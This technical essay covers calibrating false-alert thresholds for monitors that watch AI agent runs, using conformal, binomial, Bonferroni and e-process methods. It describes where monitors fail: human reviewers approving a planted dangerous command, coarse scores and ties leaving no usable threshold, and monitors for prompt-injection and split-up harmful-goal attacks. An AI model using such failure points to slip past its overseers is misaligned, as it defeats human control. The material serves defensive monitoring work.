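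In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks (attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards) raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The number is almost the same, but it is per conversation, and an unnecessary refusal leaves the user without an answer.

### Do people stop paying attention?

The calculations for the company assume that a reviewer who receives a true alert acts on it. But Axelsson thought that a security officer with time to investigate every alarm would still learn to ignore them if most were false. If he is right, a false-alert limit based only on review capacity is too high.

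Axelsson based this on studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships, and had no experiments from computer security. The studies suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. He also repeated old advice that burglars should test an alarm during business hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected commands while working on coding tasks. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in the request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked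 89% of the same commands.

We would expect a drop like the one from 17% to 5% if people tire of false alerts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why 83% of testers missed the command early on. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it wanted to make the default. These requests also aren't alerts from a detector. Almost all of them are harmless, so the study shows how people behave when precision is close to zero. That may be a poor guide to how they behave at 7% precision, and is probably a worse one at 50%.

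The effect on the company's budget could still be large. If reviewers act on only a share h of the true alerts, d × h replaces d in the break-even formula. If the company's reviewers did no better than the testers, they would stop about one bad run a day instead of eight. The break-even rate at $10 a review would fall from 4.0% to 0.5%, and a 1% false-alert rate would lose money. People who read flagged runs full-time will surely do better than that, and the company can measure h by slipping known bad runs into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

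### A fixed budget or a threshold based on costs?

For the company, the highest acceptable false-alert rate is 0.08% if precision must be 50%, 0.1% under the rule from seizure research, about 0.9% given its review capacity, and 4.0% if the costs must break even. The wide range reflects a disagreement about whether to fix the false-alert rate first or let the costs determine it.

A fixed budget has the advantage of requiring little information. The company knows how many alerts its reviewers can read and has thousands of clean runs from which to set a threshold. A threshold based on costs also requires the base rate, the detection rate and the value of a true alert, and errors in these estimates multiply. If bad runs were half as common as the company thought, and catching one saved half as much, the break-even rate would be 1.0% instead of 4.0%. There are also some harms that nobody can or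 should put a price on, as Feng and colleagues objected.

A fixed budget can commit people to a detector that does more harm than good, which is the case for using costs instead. In *RESCUE*, no detector could have met the costs at a 5% target, even though that target looked ordinary. Capacity is also partly a choice. At a precision of 7%, the company spends about $125 on false alerts for each bad run it catches, so hiring more reviewers might be worthwhile if a true alert saves $500. Having time for 100 reviews also doesn't justify sending 100 alerts if the last 50 catch almost nothing.

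When alerts go to a person, a budget based on capacity seems the better starting point, because the company can enforce it. The company should then calculate the break-even rate with pessimistic values and lower the budget if it exceeds that rate. If bad runs are half as common and half as costly as expected, a budget of 0.9% is still just low enough, but only if reviewers catch nearly every bad run the detector flags. When an alert stops the run automatically, no queue limits the number of alerts, so the company has to estimate the costs, however roughly.

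## How is the threshold set on data kept apart from the test set?

After choosing a budget, the company needs a threshold that meets it. The simplest case is a detector that gives each run one score and raises an alert when the score is above the threshold. (An agent's run produces a score at every step, but the company can reduce these to a single number, such as the highest.) The true false-alert rate is the share of all clean runs, including future ones, that score above the threshold. Nobody can observe that share directly, so the company has to estimate it from a sample of clean runs and leave a margin in case the sample is unusual.

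### The order of work

1. Write down what counts as an event, the budget α, and how sure the company wants to be of meeting it.
2. Train the detector and make every choice about its design on the training data.
3. Freeze the detector. From now on, nobody changes its weights, its prompt or the way it computes the score.
4. Score the clean calibration runs and set the threshold from those scores alone.
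5. Freeze the threshold, run the detector once on the test data, and report the false-alert rate and the detection rate.

Anyone who goes back to step 2 after seeing the test results needs a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

### Leaks between the sets

If training runs get into the calibration set, the threshold will be too low. The detector was trained to score those runs as clean, so it gives them lower scores than it would give new clean runs. A detector that had memorised its training runs could score all the clean ones at zero, and a threshold just above zero would then flag almost every new run. Blakely's thresholds had a milder form of this problem.

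If training runs get into the test set, both measured rates look too good, because the detector gives low scores to the clean runs it has memorized and high scores to the bad ones.

Information can also leak between sets when no run appears in both. Suppose an agent attempts the same task five times, and a random split puts two attempts in the training data and three in the calibration data. The detector has then been trained on runs very similar to those three. All attempts at a task should therefore go into the same set.

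Choosing between detectors can cause another leak. Suppose the company trains 20 detectors, sets a threshold for each on the same calibration runs, and keeps the one that catches the most bad runs. If each threshold independently has a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Lower thresholds catch more bad runs, so the comparison favors detectors whose thresholds are too low. The guarantee in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* therefore requires a score fitted and tuned on training data only.

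If someone picks the threshold on the test set, the measured false-alert rate will meet the budget whatever the true rate is. Pramod and colleagues chose their main thresholds on the same benign transcripts that they used to measure false alerts. To check how much this affected their results, they drew 500 random splits, set each threshold on 10% of the benign transcripts, and measured the results on the rest.

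For attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the detection rate hardly changed. But the share of attacks in which the first alert came at the right time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, fell by about 12 percentage points on average. With one underlying model, this share fell from 43% to 26% for the monitor that read the whole transcript and judged the agent's current action, while a simpler monitor that saw only the current message stayed at 33% and so did better.

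Detection and timing respond differently to the threshold. Lowering it never catches fewer attacks, so the best threshold for detection is the lowest one the budget allows. It doesn't always improve timing, because a stricter threshold can delay a premature alert until the right moment. A researcher who chooses the threshold on the test set can search for the one with the best timing, and Pramod and colleagues attribute the gap to this search, not to overfitting. A team with labelled attacks in its development data might therefore recover some of the gap without tuning on the test set.

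### Why the plain quantile is too lenient

Suppose the calibration set has 100 clean runs and the false-alert budget is 5%. If the threshold is set at the 95th lowest score, five runs score above it, so the measured false-alert rate is 5%. The expected true rate is 6/101, or 5.9%, which is over the budget.

To see why, take a new clean run and sort it in with the other 100. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning we could swap them without changing their joint distribution, the new run is equally likely to land in any of 101 places. It would set off an alert in six of them, because five runs are above the threshold: one place is below all five, four are between them and one is above all five.

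The error is larger in smaller samples. With 20 calibration runs and one above the threshold, the expected false-alert rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the budget. With 10,000 runs, it is 5.01%.

Cross-validation doesn't reliably keep the true false-alert rate within the chosen limit. Tong and colleagues split the clean cases into five parts, measured the false-alert rate on each, and chose the lowest threshold whose average rate was at most 5%. In their simulation, the true rate still exceeded 5% about half the time, as it did without cross-validation.

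### A guarantee on average

The same counting argument gives a better rule. With n calibration runs and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, a new clean run has n + 1 − k places where it would set off an alert, so

P(false alert) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

For this to be at most α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The lowest threshold that satisfies it has rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 runs and a 5% budget, k is 96. Four runs score above the threshold, and the expected rate is 5/101, just under 5%. With 20 runs, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest calibration score.

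This is the rule of split conformal prediction. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) credits conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, who began developing it in the late 1990s. The rule meets the false-alert budget for any detector because its guarantee depends only on the order of the scores, but a bad detector will still miss most of the events.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the true rate differs from one calibration set to another but is fixed once calibration is complete. If the company's 200 clean runs happen to have unusually low scores, its threshold will be too low for as long as the company uses it.

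*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for independent runs without tied scores, the true false-alert rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With 200 runs and a 5% budget, k is 191, and the true rate averages 5.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. It exceeds the budget for 45% of calibration sets and exceeds 7.7% for one set in 20.

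### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Tong and colleagues' rule limits the chance that the calibration set produces a threshold so low that the true false-alert rate exceeds the budget. The user chooses this limit, δ, in addition to the budget.

Let c* be the score that exactly a share α of all clean runs exceed. The company doesn't know c*, but it does know that a threshold breaks the budget only if it is below c*. The k-th lowest calibration score is below c* only if at least k of the n calibration scores are. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of being below c*, so we can count them like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of breaking the budget is therefore

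v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The rule is to take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

With 200 runs and both α and δ at 5%, v(195) is 6.2% and v(196) is 2.6%, so the threshold goes at the 196th lowest score. The three methods compare as follows:

| 200 clean runs, 5% budget | Plain quantile | Split-conformal rule | Binomial rule |
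|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the threshold | 190 | 191 | 196 |
| Calibration runs above it | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Expected true rate | 5.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | 58% | 45% | 2.6% |

The binomial rule produces, on average, only half the allowed false-alert rate, so the detector catches fewer events than it would at the full rate. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, clean scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 and event scores follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with these scores would catch 64% of events at a false-alert rate of 5%, but only 52% at 2.5%.

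The binomial rule also requires independent runs, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that the split-conformal rule needs. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. If 1,000 calibration runs consist of 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, they contain much less information than 1,000 runs on different tasks, and v(k) will be too optimistic.

### Who needs which guarantee?

A guarantee on the average false-alert rate is enough for someone who sets many thresholds and cares about the total. Suppose a vendor uses the split-conformal rule to set a separate threshold for each of 1,000 customers, with 200 clean runs per customer. If the customers have equal traffic, about 5% of all their clean runs will set off an alert, as the vendor promised. But about 450 customers will have a true false-alert rate above 5%, and about 50 will have one above 7.7%. Each customer has only one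 threshold, so each would prefer the binomial rule.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls these unlucky cases bad calibration events and notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean. In safety verification, where engineers compute which states a system could reach, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses a guarantee for the specific calibration set being used. It calculates how many calibration cases this guarantee requires from the Beta distribution.

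The company should use the binomial rule because it has one threshold and a fixed number of reviewers. It has so many clean runs that the extra certainty reduces detection only slightly. With one day's 9,990 clean runs and a 1% budget, the split-conformal rule leaves 98 runs above the threshold and the binomial rule leaves 83 (with δ at 5%). Using the binomial rule instead lowers the expected number of false alerts from 99 a day to 84. For a detector like the one in Tong and colleagues' simulation, the detection rate would fall from 37% to 35%.

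Neither rule guarantees that the rate measured in step 5 will be within the budget. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured rate varies more than the true one, because a finite test set adds chance error. With 200 calibration runs, 200 clean test runs and the split-conformal rule at 5%, a team that makes no mistakes will still measure a false-alert rate of 8% or more about 11% of the time. The team should report that rate. If it raises the threshold to lower the rate, it is using the test set to choose the threshold.

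### How many clean cases does it take?

Both rules need a minimum number of calibration scores, because the highest threshold available is the highest score, k = n. The split-conformal rule requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α. For the binomial rule, the chance that all n scores fall below c* must be at most δ, so (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Budget | Split-conformal rule | Binomial rule, δ = 5% |
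|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer clean cases than this, either rule can guarantee the false-alert rate only with a threshold that no score exceeds, so the detector never alerts. Even with the minimum number, one clean case with an unusually high score could set the threshold and make the detector miss most events.

Tong and colleagues also give a minimum of 59 cases. They list two more minimums, 45 for a 10% budget with δ at 5% and 29 for a 5% budget with δ at 10%, but their formula gives 29 for the first and 45 for the second. Whether a study has enough data can depend on the choice of rule. Gao's browser-agent task has 23 clean cases, which is enough for the split-conformal rule at budgets of 5% and 10% but not for the binomial rule, which needs 59 and 29.

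One day's clean runs are enough for the company at every budget in the table. They would also be enough for a false-alert rate of 0.08%, which the company needs for a precision of 50%. That rate requires at least 1,249 clean runs under the split-conformal rule and 3,744 under the binomial rule. A precision of 90% needs a false-alert rate of 0.009%, which raises the minimums to more than 11,000 and 33,000 clean runs, or two to four days of runs.

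Assuming a shape for the score distribution avoids the minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung-cancer dataset with 181 patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. The binomial rule would need 59 mesothelioma cases, nearly twice as many as there are, to limit the share that a test misses to 5%. Their alternative assumes that the measurements in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, which lets them calculate the threshold instead of reading it off the ranks. This works with few cases, but the guarantee depends on the assumption. For a detector with a 0.1% budget, the assumption would have to hold for the highest-scoring 1 in 1,000 clean runs, and a small sample contains almost none of those runs with which to check this.

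### Why rare events don't prevent calibration

Neither rule uses any bad runs, so the company can set its threshold even if it has never recorded one. The formulas also don't use the base rate, so the guarantee would still hold if bad runs became ten times as common, provided the clean runs still looked the same.

The company may not need to check every calibration run. Suppose it uses all 10,000 runs from one day, including the 10 bad ones. At a 1% budget, the split-conformal rule leaves 99 runs above the threshold. If all 10 bad runs are among them, the other 89 are clean, and the false-alert rate is about 0.9%. The unlabelled bad runs make the threshold slightly too high. At a 0.1% budget, this shortcut is much more likely to make the detector miss bad runs, because the rule leaves only nine runs above the threshold and all nine could be bad.

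Because bad runs are rare, the company can estimate the detection rate only roughly from one day of data. If a one-day test set contains 10 bad runs and the detector catches 8, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. The false-alert rate from the same day is far more certain. If 100 of the 9,990 clean runs set off an alert, its interval is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. If the detector kept catching bad runs at the same rate for a month, it would catch 240 of 300, and the interval for the detection rate would narrow to about 75% to 84%.

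Rarity also makes calibration harder when the limit is on missed events. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss is worse than a false alert. Their data had 6,365 observations but only 60 onsets, and they used half of those onsets to train the forecasting model, leaving 30 for setting the threshold. They would have needed 45 to be 90% sure of missing at most 5% of onsets. They suggest that a 20% limit on misses is reasonable for forecasters who would accept false alerts in up to 40% of cases without an onset.

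### Tied scores

The calculations so far assume that no two runs have the same score. With ties, both rules still keep to the budget if the detector alerts only on scores strictly above the threshold, though the true rate may then be well below the budget. If the detector also alerts on scores equal to the threshold, the rate can exceed the budget because all the runs tied at the threshold set off alerts.

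Pramod and colleagues' monitors do the latter. Over the 500 splits, the monitors' false-alert rate averaged 10.8% to 10.9% on a budget of 10%, and the researchers attribute the excess to ties. Individual thresholds were much further off. The researchers set one group of 12 thresholds on just 58 benign transcripts, and the resulting false-alert rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%.

Their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Most average five ratings, which gives a fairly fine scale, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a single whole number. With a threshold of 9, its two monitors for split-up attacks flagged 13.7% and 14.5% of benign transcripts, both over the 10% limit on false alerts. The next possible threshold was 10, at which both monitors flagged no benign transcripts and each caught 55% of the attacks.

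The problem is worse when many clean cases share the top score. Any threshold low enough to produce alerts will flag all of them. If they make up more than a fraction α of the clean cases, the detector can stay within the false-alert budget only by never raising an alert.

One monitor for instructions hidden in a tool's output judged the conversation as a whole. It gave the top score to 63% of benign transcripts, so its false-alert rate could go no lower than that. The benign transcripts also contained hidden instructions, which the agent had ignored, and the monitor reacted to the instructions themselves. When the same underlying model judged the agent's actions instead, it met the 10% false-alert budget. At a 2% budget, though, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type with that model had no usable threshold.

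Such a monitor could reach a 10% false-alert rate by flagging a random 16% of the transcripts with the top score. But it would then catch only about 16% of the attacks with that score, so a finer or more relevant score is a better remedy.

Pramod and colleagues recommend reporting the number of distinct scores alongside the AUC, because a sudden drop in that number can reveal a fault. In one test, a model used its entire output limit on reasoning before it gave a rating, so the software recorded the lowest score by default. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

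### When some false alerts cost more than others

Both rules treat a clean run as a yes-or-no matter: it set off an alert or it didn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the average guarantee to losses of different sizes. If B is the largest possible loss from one run, their rule takes the lowest threshold at which

(total loss on the n calibration runs + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For a yes-or-no loss, B is 1 and the rule is the same as the split-conformal one. Suppose instead that each false alert wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, up to 10 minutes per run, and the company can tolerate an average of 0.1 wasted minutes per clean run. Then B is 10 and α is 0.1, so the company needs at least 99 calibration runs.

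Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the missed share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the limit.

The method works only if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Otherwise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however small α is. A higher threshold can remove true alerts faster than false ones, so the company couldn't use the method as it stands to limit the share of its alerts that are false. It also wouldn't work for the timing of alerts in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, where a stricter threshold can turn a premature alert into a timely one, or a timely alert into a late one.

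## How does a rate per step differ from a rate per trajectory?

A detector that scores an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alert in one run. If it raises one at 1% of the steps in clean 50-step runs, it could flag anywhere from 1% to 50% of those runs, depending on how the alerts are spread across them. Anyone who sets a limit on false alerts therefore has to decide whether it applies per step or per run, and then choose a threshold that controls that rate.

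### From steps to runs

Suppose the detector raises a false alert at each step of a clean run with probability p, independently of the other steps. It stays silent at one step with probability 1 − p, and at all T steps with probability (1 − p)^T. The share of clean runs with at least one alert is therefore

false-alert rate per trajectory = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

For the company's 50-step runs, a false-alert rate of 1% per step gives a rate per trajectory of 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The detector would flag about 3,950 clean runs a day, but the reviewers can read only 100.

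Solving the formula for p gives p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/T). To flag only 1% of clean runs, the detector can raise false alerts on at most about 0.02% of steps, or one step in 5,000.

The total also depends on how long the runs are:

| False-alert rate per step | 10-step runs | 50-step runs | 500-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

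A detector that keeps its false-alert rate to 1% per run on short tasks can far exceed that rate when the same agents take on longer tasks, even if the threshold stays the same.

Gao applies the formula to whole tasks, each of which an agent may attempt several times. If a reviewer handles all attempts at a task together, a false-alert rate of 5% per attempt becomes 22.6% per task with five independent attempts and 40.1% with ten.

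### When steps depend on each other

Real steps are rarely independent. The detector computes its score after step 31 from almost the same text as its score after step 30, so a clean run that looks odd at one step will often look odd at the next. False alerts are therefore concentrated in fewer runs, and the share of clean runs with at least one false alert is lower than the formula predicts. If the score changed only every ten steps, a 50-step run would have five independent chances of a false alert instead of 50, and a rate of 1% per step would flag 4.9% of clean runs. If the detector alerted at every step of 1% of clean runs and never in the others, both rates would be 1%.

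Gao gives limits that hold for any dependence between steps. If the rate is p at each of T steps, the rate per trajectory is at least p and at most T × p (or 100%, if that is lower). It equals T × p when no trajectory has more than one alert.

These limits are too far apart to convert a rate per step into a useful rate per run. *AEGIS*, the failure trigger with a target of 10% per step, would flag 99.5% of clean 50-step runs if the steps were independent, but perhaps only 10% if they were strongly dependent. Gao points out that more data on individual steps can't determine the rate per run. Measuring it requires grouping the steps into runs and counting the clean runs with at least one alert, which is easy if the runs have been kept whole.

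### Two detectors in opposite order

The choice of rate can decide which detector looks better. Here are invented results for two detectors on the same 1,000 clean runs of 50 steps:

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 50 | 40 |
| Clean runs with an alert | 10 | 40 |
| False-alert rate per step | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| False-alert rate per trajectory | 1% | 4% |

Detector D has a lower alert rate per step than detector C, but it flags four times as many runs. This is because C's alerts come in bursts of five, while D alerts at most once per run.

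If a reviewer reads each flagged run once, C would require about 100 reviews a day and D about 400. But if each alert blocks one action and the run continues, as in Claude Code's auto mode, D is better, with about 400 false blocks a day to C's 500. The budget should count flagged runs in the first case and individual alerts in the second, and the company should choose the unit in advance, along with the rate.

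The company's reviewers read whole runs, so its 1% false-alert rate should apply per trajectory. It can stay within that rate by dividing the 1% among the steps, by calibrating the alert threshold on each run's highest score, or by adding up evidence across steps and alerting only when the total reaches a threshold that is valid for runs of any length.

### Dividing the budget among the steps

With T steps and a budget of α, each step can have an equal share, α/T. The company sets a separate threshold for each step by applying the rank rule from the last section to the scores of clean calibration runs at that step. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the rate per trajectory is at most T × α/T = α. This is called the Bonferroni method, and it works however the steps depend on each other.

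For the company, the share is 0.02% per step, almost exactly the value given by the formula for independent steps. The method therefore leaves very little of the budget unused when steps are independent. When they are dependent, the true rate per trajectory can be far below the budget, and the detector then misses events it could have caught.

The shares can be unequal, but they have to add up to α. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), a paper on checking whether a physical model fits its measurements, includes a test that gives step t a share of α/t. Over 50 steps, those shares would add up to about 4.5 times α. The test raised a false alarm in 8.5% of 200 simulated runs in which the model was correct, exceeding its budget of 5%.

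Dividing the budget also takes a lot of calibration data, because the rank rule now requires T/α − 1 clean runs. The company would need 4,999, compared with 99 for a detector that gives one score per run. If the length of a run isn't known in advance, even more data is needed. Giving step t a share of 6α/(π²t²) keeps the total to at most α over any number of steps, but step 50 would get only 0.00024%, and setting its threshold would take more than 400,000 clean runs.

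### Calibrating on each run's highest score

A run sets off an alert exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so the company can record the highest score of each clean calibration run and apply the rank rule or the binomial rule to those scores. Each run then contributes one number instead of 50, and 99 clean runs are again enough for a 1% budget under the rank rule. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the run's highest score already reflects that dependence.

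*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) uses this method to recognise AI-generated video while it is still streaming. The paper contrasts this method with setting a threshold for each video length as if that were the only check, which lets false alarms accumulate. It also notes that the guarantee covers the total false-alarm rate over the whole video and doesn't keep the rate constant from one check to the next.

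The guarantee doesn't keep the rate constant across runs of different lengths either. Suppose half of the company's runs took 10 steps and half took 90, and the steps were independent. A threshold that flags 1% of all clean runs would flag about 0.2% of the short ones and 1.8% of the long ones, so a customer who ordered only long tasks would see nearly twice the promised rate.

Using one threshold for every step has another drawback. If the scores of clean runs usually rise towards the end, the threshold has to sit above those late scores, and the detector can then miss a score that is alarming only because it comes early. *Foresight* (2026), on robots that handle objects, therefore compares each score with what is normal at that step. With μ_t for the mean score of clean runs at step t and σ_t for their spread, it calculates each clean run's highest value of

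(score at step t − μ_t) / σ_t

and sets a threshold q on those maxima. The robot's detector alerts when the score at step t exceeds μ_t + qσ_t.

*Foresight* estimates the means and the threshold from the same clean runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), also about monitoring robots, uses one group of clean runs for the means and another for the maxima. Using separate groups is safer because reusing the same runs makes q slightly too low, just as including training runs in a calibration set does.

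*Foresight* selects the α that gives the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean runs that trigger no alert. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages its main results over α of 15%, 20% and 25%. Both choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but a company with a limited number of reviewers would have to set α in advance, based on how many false alerts they can handle.

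### Betting that a run is bad

The remaining method comes from gambling. Imagine someone who starts each run with $1 and bets at every step that the run is bad, at odds that would be fair if it were clean. In a clean run, no strategy can make the gambler richer on average. If M_t is the money after step t, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 states that, in a clean run,

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

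To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/α. The gambler's average money is still at most $1. If the gambler reaches $1/α with probability P, the average is at least P × $1/α, so P can't be more than α. With a 1% budget, the detector alerts when $1 has become $100. The number of steps doesn't appear in this calculation, so the limit holds for runs of any length, and the threshold needs no calibration data.

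*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the usual terms, e-value and e-process. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true (here, if the run is clean). If each step's e-value meets this condition given everything before that step, the running product of these e-values is an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies to it. The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation in a bad run divided by its probability in a clean one.

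For example, suppose a verifier marks 40% of the steps in bad runs and 10% of the steps in clean runs as worrying, independently from step to step. A worrying step multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and any other step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a clean run the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, as required. Three worrying steps at the start would turn the $1 into $64, and a fourth would bring it to $256 and set off an alert.

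The guarantee depends on those probabilities being right. If the verifier actually marked 15% of the steps in clean runs, the average factor would be 1.17. The gambler's average wealth in a clean run would then grow to more than $2,000 over 50 steps, and the limit of α would no longer hold.

Even with the right probabilities, a threshold of 1/α can be too strict for runs of limited length. In the example, the money jumps from $64 to $256 and is never close to $100, and many bad runs would end before enough evidence had built up. In the tests of physical models, a method with this threshold raised a false alarm in only 1 of 200 runs (0.5%), when the allowed rate was 5%.

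*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold for a fixed maximum number of steps, but the false-alert rate may exceed its limit if monitoring continues beyond that number. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) finds lower thresholds from 4,999 sequences for which the null hypothesis holds. For text of up to 700 tokens, this reduced the evidence needed for an alert by about half. The idea is the same as calibrating on the highest score, with accumulated evidence as the score.

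The null hypothesis must also be the one the user cares about. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method that ends a language model's reasoning early when a signal drifts. Ville's inequality limits how often the method stops when the signal isn't drifting, but not how often stopping early gives a wrong answer. Similarly, limiting alerts when the score isn't drifting would not limit alerts in clean runs, because a clean run's score can drift for harmless reasons.

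### An experiment with copied images

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared dividing the budget with calibrating on the maximum. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, here over 18 steps, and sometimes the image is a copy of one it was trained on. A detector that recognised this early could stop the run before the copy was finished.

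They generated 25,000 images with a model whose training data included extra copies of 100 images. They counted a run as bad if the finished image's similarity to its closest training image was above 0.9, and as clean if it was below 0.5. A small neural network scored the run after each step from one of two measurements: how sensitive the model's output was to its input, or how unevenly its internal channels were active. The thresholds came from 383 clean runs, and the tests used another 383 clean runs and 449 bad ones. With a budget of 5%, the averages over five random splits were:

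| Measurement | Method | False-alert rate per trajectory | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Division among steps | 2.1% | 99.4% |
| Sensitivity | Maximum | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| Channel activity | Division among steps | 1.7% | 99.4% |
| Channel activity | Maximum | 5.0% | 99.6% |

Dividing the budget among the steps produced less than half the false-alert rate that the budget allowed. With 383 calibration runs, the rank rule set each step's threshold at the highest clean score for that step, which an expected 0.26% of new clean runs would exceed. These rates add up to 4.7% over 18 steps. But scores at nearby steps were strongly dependent, so many of the runs that crossed the threshold at one step also crossed it at others, and only about 2% of clean runs set off an alert. With a budget of 20%, dividing it among the steps produced false alerts in 7% to 8% of clean runs, while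 using each run's maximum score produced them in 17% to 20%.

Division also needed at least 359 clean calibration runs, which Jing and colleagues barely had. The maximum needed 19.

The extra false alerts added almost no detections, because both methods already caught nearly every copy. With channel activity, they did make alerts earlier, at an average noise level of 7.7 for the maximum compared with 4.9 for division. The noise starts at 80 and falls to 5.3 by step 8, so a higher level means an earlier alert. With sensitivity, the difference in timing was negligible.

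The detection rates probably overstate how well the detector works, because Jing and colleagues left out the 17,015 images with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.9, which were 68% of the total and presumably the hardest to classify. The false-alert guarantee doesn't cover those images either, although anyone using the detector on this model would mostly encounter images like them.

### E-valuator

E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, combines accumulated evidence with calibration on the maximum. The ideal evidence would be the likelihood ratio of all the verifier's scores so far, because no other e-process grows faster in failed runs (on average, on a logarithmic scale). Nobody knows the true ratio, so E-valuator estimates it from runs with known outcomes:

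1. Split the calibration runs at random into two halves.
2. On one half, train a simple classifier for each step t. It estimates g_t, the probability that the run will succeed given the scores so far.
3. Turn this into a likelihood ratio, M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] × [π / (1 − π)], where π is the share of runs that succeed.
4. On the other half, record the highest M_t of each successful run.
5. Apply the binomial rule to those maxima, and alert when a new run's M_t exceeds the resulting threshold.

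If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success, M_t is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. The scores so far are then about six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

Steps 4 and 5 replace the threshold of 1/α, which is safe only if the ratios are exact. The binomial rule has a probability δ of setting the threshold too low, so Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a false-alert rate of 0.9α and set δ to 0.1α. The total probability of a false alert, averaged over calibration sets, is then at most α. For the company's 1% budget, step 4 would need at least 765 successful runs.

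They tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. They used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing, and repeated this over 50 random splits. E-valuator stayed within the budget on all six datasets. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a budget of 40%:

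| Method | False-alert rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier with calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The raw verifier method alerts when the verifier's estimated probability of success falls below α. This doesn't limit the false-alert rate to α, even if the estimates are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier correctly assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. With α set to 1%, the method would flag about half of all successful runs, because about half of them are in the larger group.

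Randomized Ville compares the estimated likelihood ratios with a threshold of 1/α and lowers that threshold by a random amount at the last step. It went only slightly over the false-alert limit here, but it also exceeded the limit on three other datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios are the likely cause.

The last method in the table applies steps 4 and 5 directly to the verifier's scores. Comparing its 36% detection rate with E-valuator's 78% isn't quite fair, because it used so little of its false-alert budget. The raw verifier uses the same scores with a looser threshold, so the two thresholds can be mixed to match E-valuator's false-alert rate of 31%. Applying the looser threshold to a random 40% of runs and the calibrated one to the rest would give a detection rate of 55%. E-valuator's 78% is still much better, so the estimated ratios did help on this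 dataset.

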